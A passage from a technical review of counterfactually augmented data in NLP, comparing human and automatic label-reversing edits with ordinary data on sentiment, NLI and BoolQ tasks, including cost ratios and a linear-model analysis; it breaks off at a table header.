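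The results for BERT support the prediction less fully. Losing the edited words still lowered its accuracy on Yelp much more than losing the other words did, by 31.4 points against 13.6. Losing the other words no longer helped, though replacing a smaller share of them did. With 10% of them replaced, accuracy rose to 85.4% on Yelp and 92.8% on revised reviews.

However, some of that rise seems to have little to do with causes. The researchers repeated the test with words selected by attention, a mechanism that scores how heavily a neural network draws on each word. BERT's accuracy on revised reviews rose to 91.2% when they replaced 10% of the high-scoring words, and to 92.3% when they replaced 10% of the other words. A little noise almost anywhere outside the edited words apparently helped BERT, much as randomly altered copies helped RoBERTa-large in Bae and colleagues' experiment.

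The attention test does show that the editors found something that attention did not detect. When the researchers used attention to pick the words, the sharp contrast between the picked words and the rest disappeared. The SVM scored 75.9% on Yelp after they replaced all the picked words and 74.4% after they replaced all the others.

Highlighting worked about as well as editing. In an older set of film reviews, annotators had marked the passages that justified each verdict. When random words replaced the marked passages, the accuracy of Longformer, a language model suited to long documents, fell 26 points on Yelp. When random words replaced the rest of the text instead, it fell 4 points. The paper describes this second change as a gain, although its table shows accuracy falling from 88.6% to 84.7%.

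### The same test on sentence pairs

For NLI, the researchers used SNLI pairs in which annotators had marked at least ten words as deciding the label. No neutral pairs qualified, so the only labels were entailment and contradiction, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. They fine-tuned BERT on these pairs and tested it on SNLI and on the two parts of MNLI.

| Words replaced | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
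|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| Marked words | 71.9 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| All other words | 85.4 | 70.8 | 72.8 |

Without the marked words, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell close to chance. Without the other words, it fell by about 5 points on MNLI and 6 on SNLI, so the OOD drop was slightly smaller than the in-domain drop. This difference is in the predicted direction but far from the improvement the SVM showed on reviews.

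The selection of pairs also biases the comparison. Pairs with ten or more marked words often have few unmarked ones, so replacing all the marked words destroys more of the text. In a subsample with similar numbers of each, replacing the unmarked words lowered scores by 15 points on SNLI, 12 on MNLI's matched examples and 15 on the mismatched ones. Replacing the marked words still lowered them more, by around 20 points on each test. But these results don't support the idea that the unmarked words are mainly a source of spurious features. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on nearly every word in both, so there may be little text that a model would do better to ignore.

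### Reversing the verdict automatically

Human editors are expensive, so Kaushik and colleagues also tried using four style-transfer systems, programs that rewrite a text in a different tone, to turn favourable reviews into unfavourable ones and vice versa. Each training set had about 3,400 reviews. These figures for BERT differ a little from the earlier ones because the researchers rebalanced the OOD tests so that half the reviews in each were favourable.

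| Training data | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human edits | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Originals only, same size | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| Originals and automatic edits, four systems | 61.8 to 78.4 | 62.7 to 79.3 | 77.1 to 84.7 |

The human edits beat the originals for all four classifiers on all three tests. In the paper's own results, the automatic edits beat the same amount of original data in only 8 of 48 comparisons, and in none on Amazon, although the paper describes them as often better.

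The linear model offers an explanation. Suppose an edit that reverses *r* also moves *s* a fraction *f* of the way to the other label's average. The average of *sy* is then *f* instead of zero. At *f* = 1, the pair is statistically no different from two ordinary examples, and the weights return to (1/3, 1/3). A program that makes a horror review favourable by making it sound like a romance changes *s* in this way.

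But the model predicts that results will at worst fall back to the level of ordinary data, and most of the automatic sets did worse. Poor text is the more likely reason. The systems worked sentence by sentence and cut off anything beyond 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). BERT scored 51.8% and 55.9% on revised reviews when trained only on the output of two of these systems, hardly better than guessing. It scored 90.8% when trained only on human revisions. Crudely reversing the verdict is therefore not enough, but a program that wrote clean text and changed only the verdict might have done as well as the human editors.

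### What the argument takes for granted

The case for edited pairs depends on several assumptions, and Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified model does not fully capture messy text.

Removing a spurious feature helps only if its relation to the label is much weaker in the new source. Their example is a classifier trained on book reviews. The associations it learns between genre and verdict may fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks, where removing them gains nothing.

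Editors must also be able to change the robust features without changing the rest. This is hard in language because one word can express both a robust feature and a spurious one. In a horror review, "terrifying" is praise but also indicates the genre, so replacing it changes both. Editors must change every robust feature, too, because the model will learn to treat any they leave unchanged as spurious.

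A less obvious premise is that the classifier applies the same rule to originals and revisions. A linear model can only apply one rule, so opposite associations cancel. A more flexible model could in principle learn that "horror" predicts a negative label in reviews that read like originals and a positive label in reviews that read like revisions. BERT could usually distinguish originals from revisions, so it had some of the information it would need to do this.

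Finally, in the linear model, a classifier uses a spurious feature because it is informative. Neural networks may also use one because it is easy to learn. According to *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), researchers often attribute such shortcuts to the simplicity of spurious features and to large models' tendency to learn simple patterns. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) likewise treats the robust features as harder to learn. Edited pairs should still help, because the easy feature no longer predicts the label on them. But the argument that ordinary data can never help is weaker here, since a larger sample or a different training procedure might get the model to learn the harder feature.

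### Newer theory on pairs and sources

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives stronger support for the distinction between more data and different data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear Gaussian model with several training sources and defines a quantity, γ (gamma), that measures how much the spurious features' behaviour differs between sources. If the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every source, no method can identify the robust features, whatever the sample size.

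Once the sources do differ, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E*γ²)

where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of robust ones and *E* the number of sources. Doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter. The formula assumes that the sources differ in every spurious direction, since a large difference in one feature reveals nothing about another.

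Edited copies fit Zhou and colleagues' scheme as a second source in which *s* has the opposite relation to the label, though their paper does not analyse edited text. Their simulations also give an idea of the relative value of difference and quantity. When γ was raised from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of robust features their method correctly picked out rose from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using 2,000 examples instead of 200 raised that share from 70% to 100%.

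More examples therefore do help when the sources differ. On ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious clue to the label, ordinary training on sources with different colour patterns reached 69% OOD accuracy with 500 images and 90% with 2,000. The extra 1,500 images were ordinary ones, so this result qualifies the claim that quality matters more than quantity.

Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, analyse pairs directly, though theirs keep the label. Each pair shows the same content with an irrelevant change, such as one bird against two backgrounds. The method takes the differences within pairs, estimates from them which directions in a pretrained model's features to ignore, removes those directions and then fits a classifier. With enough pairs, the part of the error bound that comes from estimating the directions is proportional to

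(√*q* + *q*) · √((*d* + log(1/η)) / *m*)

Here *m* is the number of pairs, *d* the number of features, η the permitted chance that the bound fails, and *q* the noise in the pairs relative to the weakest variation they are meant to reveal. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves this term. The theorem already assumes unlimited labelled data from the training source, so adding more would not reduce the term.

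What the pairs vary can matter more than how many there are. Bai and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, pictures in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading clues to the type of car. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of car, background and object was 20.4% with ordinary training, 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, 43.8% with 256 that varied only the object, and 71.9% with 128 of each. Training with the background pairs alone also made the classifier rely more on the object, which lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 68.4% when only the object was misleading.

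All of these methods add knowledge that the labelled examples lack. *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) describes augmentation in general this way, with the example that copying an image in several tints shows a model that tint can vary. The paper's own method uses known causal relations to recombine the parts of the data that a fitted model leaves unexplained, with theoretical support for improved accuracy in linear Gaussian settings. An editor similarly adds a judgement about which words determine the verdict. If a comparison matches only the number of examples, the unaugmented model doesn't get that judgement in any form.

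How a model uses the pairs may matter too. In the worked example, revisions that made up 8% of the training set did little to reduce the weight on *s*, because the fit treated them like any other examples. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) proposes a training method that often needs pairs equal to less than 3% of the training data. The method keeps the pairs apart from the main set, checks whether the model's output changes within a pair when it should not, and applies a separate correction that takes priority when the change is large.

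## Comparisons at equal size and equal cost

A worker who edits a film review to reverse its verdict adds a judgement about which words decide the verdict, but also adds one more review to the training set, and any extra review might have helped. To separate the two effects, researchers compare the edited set with an unedited set of the same size or cost. Editing has mostly done less well in these comparisons than in the first results on film reviews.

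### What equal size leaves unequal

"Size" nearly always means the number of examples, but when one set contains edited data, two sets of equal size can differ greatly in other ways. Kaushik and colleagues built their NLI training set of about 8,300 examples from 1,666 seed pairs, each with four edited copies. A random sample of 8,300 SNLI pairs has five times as many original pairs. The total amount of text should be similar, but much of the text in the edited set is repeated.

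A model learns in steps, adjusting its weights after each small batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. When two models train for the same number of epochs on sets of different sizes, the model with more data also takes more training steps.

The table gives word counts and training steps for the three training sets that Huang and colleagues compared. The word counts are theirs, and the step counts follow from their limit of 20 epochs, assuming batches of 32.

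| | CAD | Ordinary SNLI | Seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 8,300 | 8,300 | 1,700 |
| Separate starting points | 1,700 | 8,300 | 1,700 |
| Distinct words | 4,800 | 6,200 | 3,500 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 21,600 | 30,400 | 13,000 |
| Distinct four-word sequences | 42,500 | 60,200 | 21,500 |
| Training steps, at most | 5,200 | 5,200 | 1,050 |

No single control matches CAD in every row. Ordinary pairs provide the same number of examples and training steps but come from more starting points. The seeds match CAD in starting points, with fewer examples and steps. Training on the seeds for 100 epochs would equalise the steps, but the model would see each seed five times as often and might memorise it.

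### Sentence pairs at equal size

Huang and colleagues used both controls. They trained RoBERTa-base on the CAD, on five different random samples of ordinary pairs, and on the seeds. For each training set, they did 20 runs with randomly chosen settings and compared the median scores. They tested OOD performance on the 20,000 pairs in MNLI's validation set.

Training on CAD gave higher accuracy on MNLI than training on the seeds, but no higher than training on the ordinary samples. The edited copies therefore helped no more than another 6,600 ordinary pairs would have.

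Joshi and He later ran a similar comparison with two models, each trained five times. BERT reached 60.2% on MNLI after training on CAD and 59.7% after training on an equal number of ordinary pairs, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa reached 70.0% with CAD and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He attribute RoBERTa's result to its pretraining on more general text, which they say lets it learn from ordinary pairs most of what the edits were supposed to teach.

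Huang and colleagues also tested their models on ten categories of difficult examples, including antonyms, spelling errors and logic. On most categories, CAD and ordinary data again gave similar results. All their models scored below 3% on HANS, which was too low to tell the training sets apart.

Results were different on the negation test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MNLI validation set without changing the right answer. The model trained on CAD did worse than the model trained on ordinary pairs, and worse than the one trained on the seeds alone. The second result means the edited copies must have done some harm, because the CAD set includes all the seeds and so can't be less varied than they are.

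Huang and colleagues suspected that the editors had strengthened an association already present in SNLI, between negation words and the label "contradiction". Joshi and He counted the examples with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis and found that contradictions made up a larger share of them in CAD than in ordinary SNLI data. In their own runs, accuracy on the negation test was 49.6% after training on CAD and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs. Because that test uses an artificial phrase, "and false is not true", they also collected MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contained a negation word but did not contradict the premise. Accuracy on these was 55.7% with CAD and 63.3% with ordinary pairs. These figures vary by several points from run to run, but accuracy was lower with CAD on both tests.

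This could happen because a worker who has to make a sentence false with as small a change as possible will often add "not". The worked example with two features assumed that an edit leaves spurious features unchanged, but here the edit introduced one.

### Variety and training time

Huang and colleagues attribute the gain over the seeds to variety. Adding the edited copies roughly doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences, from 21,500 to 42,500, and accuracy also rose. On this account, the copies helped because they were additional text, and the contrast within each pair contributed little. Ordinary text added more variety. By the counts in the table, each further ordinary pair added about 6 new four-word sequences, compared with about 3 for each edited copy.

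Variety is probably not the whole explanation. The ordinary samples had over 40% more distinct four-word sequences than the CAD, so if accuracy depended only on variety, models trained on them should have been clearly more accurate. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, they only matched the models trained on CAD. Perhaps additional variety no longer helped much at that level, or perhaps the contrast within CAD's pairs partly made up for its lower variety. Joshi and He's RoBERTa result, where ordinary data led to clearly higher accuracy, fits the variety explanation better.

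The gain over the seeds could also come partly from longer training, since the model trained on CAD could take five times as many steps. Huang and colleagues used early stopping, which ends a run when accuracy on validation data stops improving, so more steps might not have helped the seed model. It's hard to be sure without a run that gives the seed model the same number of steps. This is less of a concern when comparing CAD with ordinary pairs, because both sets allow the same number of steps.

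### Why film reviews gave a different answer

For film reviews, models trained on Kaushik and colleagues' edited set outperformed models trained on an equal number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter. The controls may partly explain the contrast with NLI. Each seed review has only one edited copy, so the edited review set contains half as many starting points as its control, while the edited NLI set contains a fifth as many. Editing therefore reduces variety much more in the NLI comparison, even though both comparisons use sets of equal size.

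The texts also differ. IMDb reviews average 233 words, many of them about the plot or the cast, and most of those words could change without affecting the reviewer's verdict. An edited copy can therefore neutralise many spurious features. An NLI pair is a couple of sentences, and almost any word in it can matter, as the experiments with random words suggested.

A third difference is that the review results came from BERT and simpler classifiers, while Huang and colleagues' NLI results came from RoBERTa. On NLI, BERT did about equally well with CAD and with ordinary data, but RoBERTa did worse with CAD. On reviews, Bae and colleagues found in 2025 that human edits lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on Yelp. So some of the apparent difference between tasks may be due to comparing weaker models with stronger ones.

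In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) trained DeBERTa-base on the full IMDb training set plus 1,700 extra examples. These were either Kaushik and colleagues' human-edited reviews or unedited film reviews from Amazon.

| Training data | IMDb | Yelp | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 90.98 | 90.04 | 84.63 | 75.30 |
| IMDb reviews and human edits | 91.30 | 91.31 | 88.19 | 75.77 |
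| IMDb reviews and Amazon film reviews | 91.23 | 84.48 | 73.16 | 69.67 |

Most of editing's 15-point lead on SST-2 at equal size comes from the bottom row, where adding the Amazon reviews made the model much worse. The 11-point drop is odd, because the additions were just 7% more film reviews and SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews. Dixit and colleagues don't explain the drop, and it could reflect some peculiarity of the reviews they added. They describe the Amazon reviews as in-domain data, but the reviews come from a different site than the original training set, so this is not a size-matched control in the usual sense.

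The top row is a more trustworthy baseline. The edits improved on it by 3.6 points on SST-2, 1.3 on Yelp and 0.5 on tweets. Scores varied by less than half a point between runs, so the gains on SST-2 and Yelp look real, though the edited set is also slightly larger than the baseline set.

A stricter control would alter the same seed reviews without human judgement. Bae and colleagues' randomly altered reviews come close to this, and they beat the human revisions on all four tests. For older models, equal-size comparisons of review data support editing. For newer models, the advantage is smaller and may not depend on reversing the verdict.

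### A budget for questions and edits

An edited example that is only as useful as a new one is still worth buying if it costs less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) centred their study on this point in *Natural Perturbation for Robust Question Answering*, a version of *More Bang for Your Buck*.

The researchers gave crowd workers a yes/no question from BoolQ, its answer and the passage behind it. The workers edited the question to reverse the answer, adding or removing at most four terms. They kept editing until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the right answer. Other workers then answered each edited question, and the researchers dropped those without a consistent majority answer. Some edited questions kept their original answer. Each original question and its edits form a cluster, with 4.3 questions on average.

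Measure the budget *b* in units of one new question, so that an edit costs *r* units. The paper calls *r* the cost ratio. A cluster of *c* questions contains one seed and *c* − 1 edits, so it costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*. With *C* clusters, the budget is

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) · *C*

and the number of questions it buys is

*cC* = *cb* / (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)

A budget that covers 1,500 new questions buys about 754 clusters of four questions at *r* = 0.33, because each cluster costs as much as 1.99 new questions. The table gives the number of clusters for other ratios.

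| Cost ratio *r* | Clusters | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 754 | about 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 536 | about 2,140 |
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| No edits | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large at this budget, with and without edits, and averaged the results over five random selections of the data. Besides BoolQ's own test, they used 339 edited BoolQ questions that experts wrote and 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, a separate reading comprehension dataset. MultiRC is the better OOD test because it comes from a different source and contains no edits.

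At a cost ratio of 0.33, buying edits raised accuracy by about 10% on the expert edits and 5% on MultiRC. The gains shrank as edits became more expensive, but Khashabi and colleagues still call them notable at 0.6 and conclude that edits are worth buying up to about that ratio.

Editing a question brings no clear gain when it costs as much as writing a new one. In a separate experiment at this cost ratio, the researchers held the total at 3,700 questions and let clusters grow from one question to four, which cut the number of seed questions from 3,700 to 951. They report that cluster size did not affect model quality, although Huang and colleagues summarise the findings at this ratio as similar or worse performance.

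A tie is still a good result for editing. All the questions in a cluster share one passage, so 951 passages worked as well as 3,700, which matters to anyone who has few real examples and can't get more. If an edited question is worth as much as a new one, as the tie implies, editing should save money at any cost ratio below 1. In that case, 0.6 is only where the gain became large enough to notice, not the true break-even point.

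### What the budget comparison leaves out

The gain at a ratio of 0.33 comes from comparing a model trained on 3,000 questions, with edits, to one trained on 1,500. Khashabi and colleagues trained each model for 7, 9 or 11 epochs, choosing the number by performance on validation data. At the same number of epochs and the same batch size, the model with edits took twice as many steps. They could have measured the effect of the extra steps by training the other model for twice as long. Cost-matched comparisons nearly always have this weakness, because the same budget buys more of the cheaper examples, and a larger set means more training steps.

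Workers also kept revising the edited questions until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in its answer, and the researchers then used those questions to train RoBERTa. The ordinary questions were not selected for difficulty in this way, so some of the benefit may come from using hard questions rather than from making minimal changes. One could choose hard questions without editing any.

An appendix compares the complete datasets, which happen to be almost the same size. The table shows RoBERTa's percent accuracy.

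| Training questions | MultiRC | Expert edits | BoolQ | Crowd workers' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,427 original | 70.3 | 71.1 | 86.1 | 68.7 |
| 9,727 in edited clusters | 76.5 | 69.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Both | 78.8 | 76.4 | 85.5 | 81.1 |

This is effectively another size-matched control, and its results are mixed. Training on the edited clusters scored 6 points higher on MultiRC, about 2 points lower on the expert edits, where it had done best in the budget experiment, and 7.5 points lower on BoolQ. The tests are small, so 6 points on MultiRC is only 16 questions. Training on both sets gave the best result on both OOD tests and nearly preserved accuracy on BoolQ. This is a good argument for adding edits to existing data, but a weaker one for collecting them instead.

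### What an edit really costs

The budget argument depends on *r*, and the ratio of 0.33 is partly a guess. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edit, but they didn't know what a BoolQ question had cost, so they assumed $0.60 as a typical price for writing one. However, BoolQ's questions occurred naturally, so nobody paid workers to write them.

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured annotation time directly in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. They hired 19 professional annotators to write three NLI hypotheses for each premise, one per label. In the basic version of the task, the annotators started with empty text boxes. In one variant each box already contained a copy of the premise, and in another a similar sentence from Wikipedia. The annotators could edit or delete this text. All three versions took 3 to 4 minutes per premise, which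 puts *r* close to 1, although the researchers had expected editing to be faster because it involves less typing.

The annotators' task differed from making CAD, because they weren't changing an example that already had a label. But the comparison is unusually clean, because each version produced 8,500 training examples with three hypotheses per premise and took about the same amount of time.

The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on each set. In the table, "hypothesis only" is the model's accuracy on the set's own validation data when it can't see the premise, which shows how well the hypothesis's wording alone predicts the label. The next two columns show results on MNLI and on the GLUE diagnostic set, a collection of difficult pairs written by experts. The diagnostic score is a correlation multiplied by 100. For the last column, the researchers trained the model further on each of the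 eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark and averaged the scores.

| How annotators wrote hypotheses | Hypothesis only | MNLI | GLUE diagnostic | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an empty box | 57.9 | 81.5 | 40.5 | 72.2 |
| By editing the premise | 40.4 | 79.8 | 35.5 | 69.6 |
| By editing a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.6 | 33.9 | 70.3 |

As its advocates hoped, editing reduced the clues in the hypothesis (first column). When annotators edited the premise, the label was much harder to predict from the hypothesis alone, and the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. The opposite happened in Kaushik and colleagues' data, so the effect of editing on a spurious feature seems to depend on how the task is set up. However, removing these clues didn't improve the models' results on other datasets. The only result better than free writing was for similar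 sentences on MNLI, by one point. XLNet showed the same pattern as RoBERTa on SuperGLUE, though SuperGLUE is weaker evidence about OOD accuracy because the models were trained on each task before being tested on it.

The order of work may even have favoured editing, because many annotators worked on several versions in turn and had received more feedback by the later ones. Free writing still gave better results, although it came first.

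For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers edit test examples from ten datasets. The 339 expert edits of BoolQ come from this work. An edit usually took 1 to 3 minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, though an edit for grammatical analysis took 15 minutes. These times are useful for planning, but they don't establish that edits cost as much as new examples, because Gardner and colleagues give no time for writing a new one. They suggest that editing often takes less effort. Their editors were also experts in the task, whose time costs more than a crowd worker's.

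For *CoSIm* (2022), a dataset about imagined changes to pictured scenes, workers earned $0.35 for writing a question and the same for writing a change to the scene. Each task took about 2 minutes. This again suggests a ratio near 1, though describing a change to a picture differs somewhat from editing an example.

In pilot runs for Kaushik and colleagues' NLI data, workers took about 4 minutes to revise a sentence. Bowman and colleagues' annotators wrote a new hypothesis every 60 to 80 seconds. If the two groups were comparable, an edit cost about three times as much as a new pair. Each cluster has one seed and four edits, so it would cost as much as 13 new pairs, and all 1,666 clusters would cost as much as about 21,700. The comparison is rough, since experienced professionals probably work faster than crowd workers in a pilot. By this estimate, Huang and colleagues' control of 8,300 pairs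 favored the edited data. They assumed only that edits and new examples take similar time, and on that basis saw no obvious value in paying crowd workers to edit NLI training data.

Film reviews are a more extreme case, because reviewers write them for free and add their own star ratings. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and kept half, so each usable revision cost about $1.30. Ordinary reviews cost nothing to download, so a cost-matched control would use at least the full set of 19,000 originals. Their Amazon, Yelp and Twitter results don't include this comparison.

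### When a model writes the edits

If a language model writes the edits, *r* can fall almost to zero. The budget for 1,500 questions then covers 1,500 seeds plus three edits of each, giving clusters of four with 4,500 edits in total. Khashabi and colleagues simulated free edits with 1,000 seeds and found that accuracy kept rising as clusters grew from one question to four. When edits are free, the formula puts no limit on cluster size, but Khashabi and colleagues expect that very large clusters would fill up with near-duplicates.

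The computation is cheap. Stacey and colleagues (2025) estimated that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 pairs costs $5, or a twentieth of a cent per pair. Having a small model write a pair of sentences should also cost well under a cent.

The main remaining expense is checking the label. *CEBaB* (2022), a set of reviews in which workers changed the opinion of one aspect at a time, paid $0.25 for an edit and $0.35 for checking a batch of ten, so one check cost a seventh as much as one edit. Liu and colleagues paid more for WANLI, at $0.12 for each annotation of a machine-written pair, or $0.24 per pair with two workers.

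At $0.24 per edit and an assumed $0.60 per new question, the cost ratio is 0.4, and the budget buys about 2,700 questions in clusters of four. Dixit and colleagues found wrong labels on about 40% of their machine-written edits. If the checkers discard edits at that rate, each usable edit costs $0.40, the ratio rises to 0.67, and the budget buys only 2,000 questions. Khashabi and colleagues stopped seeing a benefit at a lower ratio than this. Correcting the labels instead of discarding the edits would avoid most of this loss, but some of the corrected edits would have the same label as their seeds.

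These calculations still compare machine-written edits with human-written examples, but a model can write new examples just as cheaply, as it did for the WANLI pairs. At $0.24 each for checking, the $900 that would pay for 1,500 human-written questions buys 3,750 checked examples, whether the model edits old ones or writes new ones. The cost ratio between edits and new examples is therefore 1, so cost gives no reason to prefer edits. The fair control for a set of machine-written edits is then an equal number of new examples from the same model, with the same checks. Both sets also benefit from whatever the model learned elsewhere, whereas only the edits do in a comparison with human-written data.

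## How many kinds of edit a dataset contains

Edited sentence pairs did no better than the same number of ordinary ones, although the linear model with two features predicts that they should do better once the spurious feature becomes misleading. Joshi and He attribute the mismatch to the model's assumption that editors change every robust feature. In their example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all editors change the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore numbers.

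### When editors change only some robust features

To see what this does to the linear model, split its robust feature *r* into two:

*r*₁ = √*a* · *y* + noise

*r*₂ = √(1 − *a*) · *y* + noise

The noise terms are independent and have variance 1, as before. Together the two features are as informative about the label as *r* was, and *a* is the share that *r*₁ contributes. The spurious feature is still *s* = *y* + noise.

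Suppose an editor reverses *r*₁ and leaves *r*₂ and *s* unchanged. Every value of *r*₂ and of *s* then appears once with each label. Least squares gives *r*₁ a weight of √*a* / (1 + *a*) and gives the other two features a weight of zero. Nothing in the edited data distinguishes an unedited robust feature from a spurious one.

| Training data | Same source | *s* unrelated to the label | *s* reversed |
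|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edited, *a* = 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edited, *a* = 0.75 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Edited, *a* = 0.5 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Edited, *a* = 0.25 | 69% | 69% | 69% |

If *s* is unrelated to the label in the new source, incomplete edits with *a* below 0.5 are worse than no augmentation. If the relationship between *s* and the label reverses, even edits with *a* = 0.25 are much better than none.

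Joshi and He put the threshold for the middle column at about 0.767. They define a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of an ideal classifier, which uses all the robust features and no spurious ones. Ordinary training has an error of 1/6. For incomplete edits, their appendix gives 1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − *a*, which is above 1/6 when *a* is below 0.767. But this derivation omits the correlation between *r*₁ and *r*₂, which are correlated because both depend on the label. Including it gives an error of (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)) and a threshold of 0.5, which agrees with the accuracies in the table. Incomplete edits can still do harm, as Joshi and He say, but over a narrower range of *a*.

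Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the problem myopia in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. They measure how closely the direction of a classifier's weights matches that of the ideal classifier's. With the strengths and variances used here, their formulas also give a threshold of 0.5.

They also show that a mixture of the two classifiers can point closer to the ideal than either does alone. At *a* = 0.5, the best mixture is right 79% of the time when *s* is unrelated to the label, compared with 76% for each classifier alone. The ordinary data keep some weight on the robust features that nobody edited, and the edited data reduce the weight on *s*. This favours adding edits to ordinary data over replacing the data with edits.

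### Training on one kind of edit

To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He used grammatical rules to sort the human edits of SNLI and BoolQ into six kinds. The counts below include the seeds.

| Kind of edit | Example | NLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase replacement | "saw" becomes "had just met" | 2,760 | 1,866 |
| Lexical | "swimming" becomes "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | "man" becomes "tall man" | 1,462 | 536 |
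| Deletion | "lazy person" becomes "person" | 562 | 44 |
| Quantifier | "many children" becomes "three children" | 344 | 414 |
| Negation | "not" added or removed | 200 | 683 |

The three most common kinds make up 84% of the NLI examples. For each kind, the researchers compared RoBERTa trained on 700 seeds and 700 edits of that kind with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each test set contained held-out edits of one kind and their seeds. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five runs.

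| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions but lowered it on lexical edits from 75.2% to 67.8%. It also raised accuracy on deletions, presumably because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category that overlaps with others, raised accuracy on three other kinds of edit but, oddly, not on phrase replacements themselves. The losses are surprising because the test edits came from the same pool of workers, which should favour any model trained on edits.

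However, some of the losses came from the particular examples the researchers had drawn. When they repeated the experiment with five different samples, training on lexical edits or phrase replacements beat training on ordinary pairs on all six tests. Only training on insertions still lowered scores, by 4 points on lexical edits and 9 on negation. The negation test has just 80 examples, so a 9-point loss is only about 7 examples. A dataset with one kind of edit can therefore work well if that kind is broad enough.

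The harm also nearly disappeared when edits were a small part of a larger set, as the calculation about mixtures would suggest. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 7,000 pairs, of which 10% were edits of one kind. When those edits were insertions, the model got 80.4% of the lexical test right, compared with 79.9% when all the pairs were ordinary.

Editing worked better on BoolQ. Replacing 683 of 9,427 questions with lexical edits raised accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested, including from 65.8% to 77.4% on lexical edits. Replacing them with negation edits lowered accuracy on lexical edits and phrase replacements by between 2 and 3 points.

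### More kinds or more examples

MNLI is a better OOD test because the editors didn't write it. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples while adding more kinds of edit. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose as they added kinds, and with all kinds included, it was higher than after training on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

This suggests that variety matters, but the experiments always started with insertions, the kind of edit that had done the most harm. Each new kind left fewer insertions in the set, so some of the rise may come from removing poor edits. Starting with phrase replacements, or adding the kinds in random order, would have separated the two effects.

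In another experiment, Joshi and He increased the size of the dataset instead. Edited data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy with edited data levelled off and ordinary data did better. Their explanation is that each new ordinary pair can bring in robust features the model has not seen, while new edits mostly repeat changes editors have already made. This also explains why they found an advantage for edited data at 1,400 examples when Huang and colleagues had found none at 8,300.

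Joshi and He found that, on questions, edited data did about as well as ordinary data at around 1,000 examples, and that adding more edited data then lowered the score on MultiRC. They suspect overfitting to a few kinds of edit. But when Khashabi and colleagues compared complete datasets, edited clusters beat original questions on MultiRC by 6 points. The two studies used different measures, F1 and accuracy, and neither study explains the disagreement.

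More kinds of edit help only if they cover more of what determines the label. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, studied classifiers for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They compared direct edits, which act on the thing being classified, with general-purpose edits, such as adding a negation. Replacing "Females" with "AI" in "Females should not commentate on sport" is a direct edit. Direct edits worked better than general-purpose ones, especially for sexism, and a varied mixture also did well. In the linear model, a direct edit would have a large *a*.

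The same study has some of the best results for editing at equal dataset size. The researchers replaced part of the original training data with edits and tested BERT on unedited data from other sources. The table gives macro F1, a score that combines precision and recall for each class and is averaged over the two classes.

| Task | OOD, originals | OOD, with edits | In-domain, originals | In-domain, with edits |
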